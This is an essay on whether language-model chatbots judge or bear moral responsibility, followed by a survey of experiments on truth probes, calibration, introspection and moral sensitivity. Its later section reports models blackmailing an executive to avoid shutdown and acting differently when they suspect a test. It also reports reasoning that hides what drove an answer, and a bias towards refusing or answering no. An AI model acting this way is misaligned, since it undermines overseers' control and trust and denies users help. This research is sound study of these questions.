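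But the network calculates the probabilities from everything in the script before the draw, and any judging would happen in that calculation. Suppose adding the airline's policy page to the script lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.7 to 0.02, while adding a page about baggage leaves it at 0.7. The calculation would then be sensitive to a reason against saying yes. Only experiments can show how reliably real models behave like this, but the sampling step doesn't prevent it. Keshet's case doesn't depend on randomness either, since under greedy decoding the program would always write "Yes" with the original script, and he would still object.

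Producing words one at a time also matters less than it may seem. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that repeatedly predicting the next token is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document. In the example, a program that drew complete replies from a list, with probabilities of 0.63, 0.24 and so on, would give customers the same answers at the same rates.

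### Three reasons for denying that a model means anything

Keshet allows that a physical process can have intrinsic intentionality, as processes in the brain presumably do. He needs a reason why the processes in a transformer don't, and for this he draws on three earlier thinkers. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure thought that words get their meaning from how they differ from other words, not from a built-in tie to things. Keshet says that transformers capture only these relations between words. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, using a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols, and thought they had to be connected to sensing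 and acting.

These arguments support different conclusions. If Searle is right, no computer understands anything just by running a program, whatever engineers train it on. Cameras and robot bodies might solve Harnad's problem. Keshet answers that models that take in images or sound still rely too heavily on text and often invent things as a result. That is evidence about current models, and later ones may do better. Keshet's conclusion covers all systems that work by next-token prediction and sampling, which is narrower than Searle's argument would justify but broader than Harnad's would.

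He also points out that the training objective concerns only statistical regularities, not meaning or truth. But the objective doesn't determine what a network has to learn to meet it. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that if training reduces prediction error far enough, over a broad enough range of possible models, it ought to produce robust models of the world. He thought the world models of the time were often fragile, and that the open question was what those systems contained, not what was possible in principle.

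In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections. The first comes from Dennett's intentional stance. If treating a system as though it had beliefs helps us predict it, perhaps nothing more is needed for it to be an agent. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system doesn't make its states mean anything to it. That reply is fair, but Dennett also attacked the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argued that human thoughts get their meaning from outside too, because natural selection shaped brains for purposes that no individual chose. If he was right, derived intentionality wouldn't disqualify a chatbot.

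Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But most functionalists also care about how a system is organised inside, so he has answered only a crude version of their view.

A third objection is that free will requires only the right kind of responsiveness to reasons, as in Fischer and Ravizza's account. Keshet accepts this but denies that transformers respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they do. The refund example casts doubt on this contrast. If the policy page changes the answer, it does so through statistical correlations, but it may also be a reason the system responds to. The same doubt applies to what he says about models that write out their reasoning. Some of them produce several solutions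 and keep the most frequent, and he is right that counting solutions isn't weighing reasons. But a model that drops a solution after finding a mistake in it comes closer to weighing reasons, and his description doesn't distinguish the two processes.

The last objection is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A person can do this too, and other people can confront her about it. A user can likewise show a chatbot both statements in one conversation and ask it to reconcile them, and it will often give a sensible answer. Keshet would say that the new answer binds the chatbot no more than the old ones did, but the argument then depends on commitment and no longer on sampling.

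### More than one true description

A complete record of a clerk's nerve cells firing would not mention customers or refund rules, but it could still be true that she checked the refund rule because she thought the customer might lose money. Likewise, a true description of a chatbot in terms of tokens doesn't rule out a true description in terms of reasons. The argument that a chatbot doesn't judge because it predicts tokens therefore needs the further premise that nothing can do both.

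In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that fine-tuning makes a language model more than a token predictor. They say that people who want to describe a model in the barest terms call it a token predictor, and not a number cruncher, because training adjusted its numbers to predict tokens. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to answer questions and give advice, so the same reasoning applies to those tasks. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to improve it for children. WD-40, by contrast, remains a product for displacing water, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never optimised it for that use.

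This argument poses little problem for Keshet. Play-Doh is a toy because of what people did with it. If a chatbot is an adviser in the same way, people give it that role, just as they make a thermometer's reading about temperature. Grzankowski and colleagues also leave aside whether models understand what they write.

Grzankowski and colleagues have a better argument, which is about explanation. One model may know which pitchers threw no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg, while another knows a lot about baking and little about baseball. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. They compare people who say a model is "just next-token prediction" with biologists who tried to explain evolution by genes alone. Describing how the parts of an organism or a paragraph come together leaves out the larger structure that makes the parts work. In a language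 model, part of that structure is the network of associations that lets many earlier tokens influence the next one.

An explanation above the level of tokens needn't involve reasons, though. Meteorologists explain weather by storms and fronts instead of single molecules, and nobody thinks a front has reasons. So the reply shows that having a mechanism doesn't by itself rule out judgment, but it doesn't show that a chatbot judges.

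### Judging as undertaking a commitment

In 2021, researchers presented Delphi, a model trained on many people's verdicts about everyday situations. Users could describe an act and get a verdict such as "It's bad". In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that such a model could be expected only to mimic the people whose verdicts it had learned from. Similarly, a poll can show that 80% of people think an act is rude without itself judging the act. Talat, Blix and colleagues also held that moral judgements have no inherent use without a way to hold an agent to account for them.

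The philosopher Robert Brandom has a general theory of why judging involves being accountable. He holds that to judge that something is so is to commit oneself to it, and others may then ask for one's reasons. Each commitment brings further ones. Someone who claims that a pot is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. A person who saw none of this wouldn't understand the word "copper". Some commitments also require action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab a toy and run, and so can't really mean it.

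People keep track of one another's commitments, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. Their standing to make commitments depends on mutual recognition. For example, someone may consider herself a good chess player, but she has that standing only if players whose opinion she respects agree.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply this theory to machines. They compare a machine's output to another of Brandom's examples, the squawk of a parrot that has learned to say "that is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a reliable instrument. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

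Sparrow and Flenady's main argument is that machines don't assert anything, because speakers are responsible for what they assert and machines can't be responsible for what they do. It follows that a machine's output isn't testimony, and that it gives nobody a reason for belief unless some person vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap. People seldom notice it because somebody has usually vouched for the machine already. Moffatt hadn't studied the chatbot's record, so on this view he had a reason to believe its reply only because the airline had put the chatbot on its website. An employee who repeated the reply and, when challenged, only cited the chatbot would be offering an excuse instead of a reason.

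In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT could already report, some of the time, that red things are coloured and can't be green. But it couldn't stop at a red light, and they think this is a reason to doubt that it had the concept of red at all. Chatbots with tools can now act on some of what they write. If one writes that an airline owes a customer a refund, for example, it may be able to issue the refund. Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible for failing to stop, and tools don't obviously change that.

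*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* discusses milder views, on which a chatbot's statements are assertions by proxy, early forms of assertion or moves in a game of make-believe, though its preferred description is "simulations of assertion". The proxy account suits a company's chatbot, since it would make the chatbot's claim about refunds Air Canada's own, which is roughly how Rivers treated it.

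### Whether the argument goes in a circle

In the four-step argument, the claim that chatbots can't judge supports the conclusion that they aren't responsible. Sparrow and Flenady reason in the opposite direction, from the claim that machines aren't responsible to the claim that they can't judge. Their reasoning isn't circular on its own, but using their conclusion to support premise 3 of the four-step argument would be circular, because the claim that chatbots aren't responsible would then be used to prove itself.

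Brandom's theory makes this circle hard to avoid. Premise 2 is that anything morally responsible can judge. If anything that judges is also morally responsible, then a being has either both features or neither, and someone unsure about one will be just as unsure about the other. Resolving that doubt requires independent evidence.

Sparrow and Flenady have an independent argument that machines aren't responsible. They think it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if we could tell that person's remorse from irritation at being caught, and that we do this by reading faces, voices and bodies. Nobody, they argue, could say what remorse would be in something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, and say that their main argument needs only the conclusion that machines aren't moral agents, whatever the reason. But if the point about bodies is right, it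 shows directly that chatbots aren't responsible, whether or not they can judge.

A better way to avoid circularity is to distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Brandom's theory requires people to be answerable for their claims, which means giving reasons when asked, accepting the consequences and withdrawing claims that fail. The four-step argument is about blame. One could therefore argue that chatbots aren't answerable for what they say, so they don't judge, so nobody can fairly blame them. This argument isn't circular, but it needs a reason to think chatbots aren't answerable, other than that they can't be blamed. On the surface, they do give reasons, draw consequences and take things back.

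Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws such a reason from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas holds that a speaker implicitly claims that her words are true, that it is appropriate for her to say them and that she is sincere. These claims depend on her relations to the natural world, to other people and to her own inner life. Monti thinks that chatbots have none of these relations and so make no such claims of their own. Like Shanahan's point about access, this argument is less convincing for the truth of a refund rule, which a chatbot may be able to look up, than for sincerity. Monti also thinks that a chatbot that could show which training sources lay behind a statement would come closer to the give and take of human conversation but still fall short of it.

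*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the view, which it attributes to Gubelmann, that fine-tuning makes a chatbot a participant in the human practice of correcting one another. It argues that participants in Brandom's sense must make commitments and be open to being held responsible, but it does not explain why a fine-tuned model fails this requirement. One possible explanation is that scorekeeping, or keeping track of one another's commitments, has to go both ways. Raters correct a model during training, but the model can't object to their ratings. *Asymmetric Communication* similarly holds that a chatbot's words cause people to keep score while the chatbot keeps none. However, a chatbot can point out that a customer who earlier said he hadn't travelled now says he has. Anyone who considers this only an imitation of scorekeeping needs to explain what real scorekeeping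 would add.

Brandom's theory is also hard to combine with Harnad's complaint that a model has only words. Brandom explains meaning by the relations between claims, not by links between words and objects, so his theory is in some ways favorable to language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) uses it to explain how these models work, but notes that they have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, who can distort those truths.

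Sparrow and Flenady mean their conclusion to apply to all machines, but it does so only if no machine could ever be responsible, which they assume in their main argument. Without that assumption, the argument from commitment counts against chatbots only as people now treat them, because standing depends on recognition, which can change. The argument is not about next-token prediction in particular, so it counts no more against a language model than against any other machine.

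### Chatbot apologies

An apology is a good test of commitment because a person who apologises takes on several commitments at once. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot had not yet been told what the question was, but it replied that it was really sorry, understood the frustration and would make sure to give correct information this time.

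The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a full, or "categorical", apology. For example, the person apologising accepts responsibility for the wrong, names the principle it violated, feels sorrow or guilt, and promises not to repeat it. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers waiting is at the other extreme, and Magnus and colleagues place chatbot apologies with it. They accept that many sincere human apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, so they give further arguments.

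One argument is that apologising requires beliefs about oneself. A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" doesn't conclude that she herself is angry. A chatbot writes "I" because the word is common in its training text, and Magnus and colleagues think that echoing first-person language doesn't produce first-person beliefs. Another argument concerns make-believe. Someone who doesn't believe in Orion can still say "look up from Orion's belt", because the pretence helps a friend find a part of the sky. Similarly, a user can learn something about the world by pretending that a chatbot makes assertions. But pretending that it apologises usually teaches the user only about an imaginary chatbot.

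Apologies also repair relationships, but only if the person apologising can change. Magnus and colleagues noted that many chatbots kept nothing from one conversation to the next and tended to apologise whenever a user complained, whether or not the complaint was justified. A person who apologised like this would only be trying to smooth things over.

Most of these faults belong to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and better engineering could remove some of them. Magnus and colleagues expect that future chatbots may apologise only when they have made a mistake, match the apology to the harm and signal credibly that they will avoid similar errors. An airline's chatbot, for example, could store a note of the mistake so that later customers get the right rule. Magnus and colleagues still think that such a system wouldn't feel remorse or take responsibility, and they doubt that it could share a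 commitment to the principle it had broken. The absence of remorse would count against any machine that can't feel it. But they base their doubt about commitment on the view that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which is close to what premise 3 has to establish. So the apologies illustrate what a commitment involves and how little a fluent sentence proves, but they add only a little independent support for that premise.

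### Brian Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgment

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at. Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suits the situation. This definition already includes responsible action, so it would be circular to argue that chatbots aren't responsible because they lack judgment in this sense. But Smith also described judgment without mentioning responsibility.

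*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review that quotes Smith's book at length, gives his example of a computer that is about to copy a file to a USB stick when a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file anyway. Smith's objection is that it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick that was there. A system with judgment takes its representations to be about a world beyond them, and it defers to the world when the two disagree.

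Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the same distinction with a cup of coffee. If the cup seemed to jump two inches into the air by itself, a sensible person would suspect that she had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, because she knows that cups don't do that. The essay adds that a system with judgment must have something at stake and care whether it gets things right.

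### What tools, vision and memory change

A chatbot that opens the airline's policy page is in a similar position to the computer with the USB stick, because someone could have put a false page at the same address. A good enough forgery would also fool a clerk, but she knows that the page and the policy are different things, and would want to know if they didn't match. A chatbot can at least write about this difference. With tools, it can compare the page with an older copy, and if the page gave customers 900 days to claim, it might suspect a typing error, much as the person in the essay doubts her eyes. Smith could object that the chatbot is still only comparing one representation with another. But a clerk comparing two documents does that too, so the difference between her and the chatbot has to be in what she understands or cares about.

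A camera might satisfy Harnad but not Smith, since the computer was already in physical contact with the stick and that wasn't enough. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* explains that Smith criticized, for the same reason, researchers who put their hopes in bodies and direct interaction with the environment.

Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, want to build systems around an internal model of the world. Scientific American argues that this would not amount to judgment, because no finite model contains everything that may turn out to matter. Instructions are incomplete in the same way. A child who has let something terrible happen may protest that he did everything he was told, and adults look after children partly because nobody can spell out everything in advance. *Asymmetric Communication* objects instead that world models are "a representation without a practice".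 That could also describe a human brain that had grown up without other people, so the objection seems to be a reason to bring machines into human practices rather than a proof that no machine could join them.

A chatbot with memory can recognise that today's complaint is about last week's answer, and a record of its mistakes can change what it does. This goes some way towards meeting Smith's requirement that anything that understands an object must also take itself to be a knower. But the chatbot's operator can delete the record, and as far as anyone can tell, the chatbot would lose nothing it cared about. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives her own view that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

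Judging may not require caring in this sense. A clerk on her last day may no longer care about the airline or its customers and still see that a reply is false and unfair. Smith could answer that the clerk still cares about the truth, at least enough not to believe that cups jump. If that is all caring means, experiments can look for it in what chatbots accept and reject. If caring means being vulnerable to loss, chatbots probably lack it, but someone would have to explain why a being with nothing to lose couldn't recognise a false statement.

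Smith's idea of judgment is also demanding. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as calling judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire, and he associated it with wisdom and even virtue. People who lack judgment in this sense are often those we blame most. Premise 2 can't require that much, or it would excuse every foolish or selfish clerk. At most, it could require the ability to distinguish how things are from how they seem and to correct oneself accordingly.

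In 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, Smith claimed that "nothing in AI as currently conceived" came close to what building a system with judgment would take. He meant this to cover deep learning generally, which includes today's language models, but not every possible machine. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes a passage from the book in which he expects that people will have to learn to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures" and fears, among other things, that people will first hand over decisions that need judgment to reckoning systems.

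## Experiments on whether language models evaluate claims and moral reasons

Researchers can test some of the claims in these philosophical arguments. They can look inside a network for differences in how it processes true and false sentences, or change one fact in a moral case to see whether a chatbot's verdict changes too. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

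### Signals of truth inside the network

As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model thousands of sentences like "Kigali is in Rwanda" and "Kigali is in Peru", and record the activations h at the end of each one. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones, and test the probe on sentences they didn't use to build it.

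Azaria and Mitchell did this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their probes sorted sentences correctly 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. But a probe built from labelled examples may pick up anything the true examples happen to share. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues therefore used no labels. They paired each claim with its denial and looked for a probe that treats the two as truth requires, by minimising

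[p(claim) − (1 − p(denial))]² + min(p(claim), p(denial))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives a claim 0.9 and its denial 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which is much better than the 0.25 of a probe that gives both 0.5. Across six models, this method was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt pushed a model towards wrong answers.

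Levinstein and Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that such probes often failed on negated sentences. A probe that correctly classifies "Kigali is in Rwanda" but not "Kigali is not in Peru" is detecting something other than truth.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences together with their opposites. In larger models, they found a direction in the activations that separated true sentences from false ones across different subjects. This direction didn't simply track how probable the text was, because in some of their sets of negated sentences the false ones were more probable. When they changed the activations along this direction while a model processed a false sentence, the model treated the sentence as true. This showed that the model was using the direction, which a probe alone can't show.

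Kenneth Li and colleagues used a similar intervention in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They shifted some of a small chatbot's activations while it answered questions about common misconceptions, and its share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists truthfulness among several behaviours that researchers have learned to adjust in this way. Li's result also means that the unaltered chatbot gave false answers even though its activations held information that could have improved them. Orgad and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), where some models encoded the right answer but repeatedly gave a wrong one. The researchers' error detectors transferred poorly between kinds of task, which suggests that there may be several signals for different kinds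 of truth rather than one.

These results count against Shanahan's claim that a model's mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to truth, at least if "sensitive" means that something in the network differs between true and false sentences and affects the output. They don't affect his point about access, because the signal still comes second-hand from human writing.

### Knowing what one knows

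Someone who gives refund advice also needs to notice when she might be wrong. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were correct. The largest models were fairly well calibrated on familiar kinds of question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. The predicted probabilities rose when the script contained a relevant document, as they should, but were less reliable on new kinds of task.

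Yet chatbots often state falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes this partly to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing with a 30% chance of being right earns more on average (0.3 points) than admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses three points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, which is worse than the zero points for abstaining. A chatbot that guesses may therefore have a usable estimate of its own reliability but have learned, under the usual scoring, to answer regardless of it.

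Asking a chatbot what is going on inside it is less reliable, because its answer may only imitate how people talk about their thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested such reports against a known internal state. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none. The conversation never named the concept, so the correct reports must have depended on the internal state.

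In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept before that point, it more often answered that the word was intended and made up a reason for it. So the model's answer about whether an output was its own seems to depend on something like a record of its earlier states. But the experiment also shows that this record is easy to tamper with, and in the first experiment even the best model failed about four times out of five.

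### Moral performance and moral competence

A chatbot that can tell true claims from false ones may still not recognise which facts matter morally. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The roadmap, which Shanahan co-wrote, is about competence, not blame. It mainly distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which also requires basing them on morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026, interview with co-author and philosopher Joshua May). Similarly, a student who copies the right answers in an exam performs well without being competent.

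The roadmap names several obstacles to testing for competence, including the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Models have trained on the standard test questions and on what people wrote about them, so Haas and colleagues want questions that no model has seen, including some designed to catch a model that fits its answers to what the questioner seems to want. One of their questions concerns an unusual case of artificial insemination within a family.

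Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie is part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test has to vary both the relevant and the irrelevant facts. It also has to repeat each question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and professions, so there may be no single answer key, and the paper suggests that different cultures may need their own evaluations. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

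Most earlier research did not try to test whether language models evaluate moral reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the models' moral abilities. All but one asked for verdicts, 96% used fixed sets of cases, and 75% compared the model's answers with a standard they treated as correct. Only a third tested moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the facts that matter, and only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In nearly every paper, the researchers had already reduced the situation to a few sentences that mentioned little except the morally important facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the model's work for it.

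About half of the papers also asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated reasons had led to those verdicts. This is a serious gap because a chatbot may make up its reasons afterwards.

Agreement with human verdicts is also weaker evidence of moral judgment than it seems. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human verdicts on real dilemmas where people largely agreed. On more divisive dilemmas, the models did not reflect the range of human opinion and relied on fewer values than people do. Both a system that had only learned the majority view and a competent judge with firm opinions would produce these results.

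### Changing facts that matter and facts that don't

The most informative experiments change one feature of a case at a time. Suppose researchers describe an airline clerk who has been asked about a refund, and a chatbot says in 40 out of 100 runs that she should check the rule before answering. The number rises to 75 when they add that the customer will buy an expensive ticket if she says yes, but only to 43 when they add instead that the customer is writing from a laptop. The relevant fact changes the count by 35 and the irrelevant one by 3, which is roughly how receptivity to reasons would appear in behavior. If the laptop had also changed the count by 35, the first result would show only that the chatbot is easily swayed.

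Early models handled irrelevant changes to a prompt badly. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment in which Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, using 50,000 pairs of outcomes. With the original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model seemed to have moral preferences, such as sparing more people instead of fewer. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and almost all of its preferences reversed. Models did much better on cases without a real dilemma.

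In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave moral dilemmas to samples of Americans and to four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing even when acting would have had the better result. Most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may say no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", although the user has to do one or the other.

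The biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas that Cheung, Maier and Lieder adapted from an internet forum. They compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Training on people's ratings may therefore make a chatbot more polite while making its verdicts depend more on wording, and a different kind of fine-tuning might remove the biases.

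*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, assigning reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. On ready-made cases, models generally did better than people without special training, but several models did worse than those people on new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

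Later work from the same group, on newer models, is more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a test made up of 1,000 short moral cases. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then repeated the question with noise, which could be an emotional story before the case, extra details inside it, or an unrelated chat history. To compare the two lists, they used another network that turns texts into vectors, with similar meanings giving vectors that point in similar directions. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

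The average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. For comparison, a model's lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A tiny older model scored at or below this level under several kinds of noise, so the test can detect failure. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of its lists stayed much the same by this measure.

Kilov and colleagues call such stability necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model that gave the same vague list for every case would also be stable. The lists here varied between unrelated cases, so that probably doesn't explain the result. But unrelated cases differ in subject as well as in their moral features, and a program could distinguish a list about a hospital from one about a football club by subject alone. A stricter test would keep the same hospital and people and change only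 one decisive fact, such as whether the patient had consented.

Sauter and Schirmer began with 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule, and rewrote each in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They asked each of 22 models about each version 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the options, so that a preference for the label "(B)" would mostly cancel out. If a model chooses to break the rule in 12 of 60 runs when the dilemma involves a stranger and in 18 of 60 when it involves a family member, the rate rises from 20% to 30%, a shift of 10 percentage points.

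Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The 132 people in a small survey shifted by similar amounts. Closeness moved people most, by 12 points. Explicitly mentioning good results moved them least, by 8 points, but had the strongest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift where they did. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to the rules more firmly and shifted less than the companies' older models.

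It isn't obvious that all these shifts are responses to reasons. Saying that a patient will die without a smuggled medicine gives a reason to smuggle it, but adding that her screams are terrible may only make the same reason more vivid. Closeness may matter morally to a father, but it shouldn't matter to an airline's chatbot. Sauter and Schirmer also point out that they included no morally irrelevant changes for comparison, so a shift of 10 points might partly measure how far a model moves whenever the text changes. (The consistent direction of the shifts is some evidence against that, since random instability would push some models the other way.)

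MORPH-1K changed morally irrelevant facts and Sauter and Schirmer changed relevant ones, but the results can't be compared directly. One study measured the features that models list, the other measured the options they choose, and most of the models were different. Together, the studies make it plausible that recent models recognise many moral reasons in a fairly stable pattern. Testing whether the pattern is regular enough for Fischer and Ravizza's account would take an experiment that varies both kinds of fact in the same cases and measures the same kind of answer.

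### Stated values and actual choices

An agent that recognises a reason may still not act on it, and most experiments measure only what chatbots write about imaginary people. Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead analysed more than 300,000 real conversations in which Claude had expressed an opinion or preference. It identified 3,307 values, including clarity, professionalism, honesty and the prevention of harm, according to IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*. Claude usually supported the values users brought up, often repeating them in the users' own words. It strongly resisted the user in about 3% of the conversations, mostly when the user asked for something that broke Anthropic's rules, such as deceptive or harmful material.

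Claude's agreement with users is weak evidence that it has values of its own, because a program that only reflected its users would also agree with someone who values personal growth. The 3% of cases in which Claude went against the user are stronger evidence, though they involved the kinds of request that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and used Claude to do much of the sorting.

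Snoswell and colleagues think that the moral understanding of current models is far ahead of their moral behaviour. They cite a study by Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in which models given home-security footage recommended calling the police over videos that showed no crime. In another example, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models blackmailed him after writing in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical.

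A person who did this would seem weak-willed or cynical. With a chatbot, the sentence about ethics may also have had no connection to the choice. The experiment was artificial because the researchers had closed off most other ways for the model to reach its goal, and the models may have noticed this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

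*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices in a short text with their choices in a longer story. Twelve models played the androids in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, using its screenshots and dialogue. In one scene, the model's character can shoot another android to get information that may protect people. In a text-only version, GPT-4.1 mini always chose to shoot, and OpenAI's o3 did so 87% of the time. In the game, neither ever did. Nine of the twelve models behaved significantly differently in the two versions by the researchers' lenient standard, and seven would after a standard correction for making twelve comparisons.

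Li and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment of a written case is a poor guide to how it acts in context. That is fair, but the shift doesn't prove that the models were inconsistent. Many people would also find it harder to shoot the other android after following the game's story for hours and seeing its face. Li and colleagues also call it inconsistent that most models would sacrifice an android to save a human being, but more than half usually refused to kill one for information that could save a human being. This doesn't prove inconsistency either, because many people see a moral difference between letting someone die in an emergency and shooting someone to make a third person talk.

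Other findings are harder to excuse. In one scene, an android can take a gun from a violent man's house to protect a child. OpenAI's o3-mini chose this option 64% of the time when it was listed first and 39% when it was listed second, although the order has no bearing on whether to take the gun. Models with built-in reasoning were no more consistent overall than models without it. All twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may behave differently.

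A model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39%. This result makes it risky to assume that a chatbot's stated moral reasons are the ones it acted on, though people also give false accounts of why they chose something.

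### Imitation as a rival explanation

Legal scholar Ignacio Cofone told IBM Think that what looks like moral reasoning in a chatbot is only the prediction of a plausible continuation. How the experiments bear on this claim depends on what kind of imitation is meant. If the model is supposed to be repeating memorised answers, results on new cases are evidence against the claim, and so is the stability of recent models under noise. The training data is unlikely to have included MORPH-1K's cases preceded by someone's unrelated chat history.

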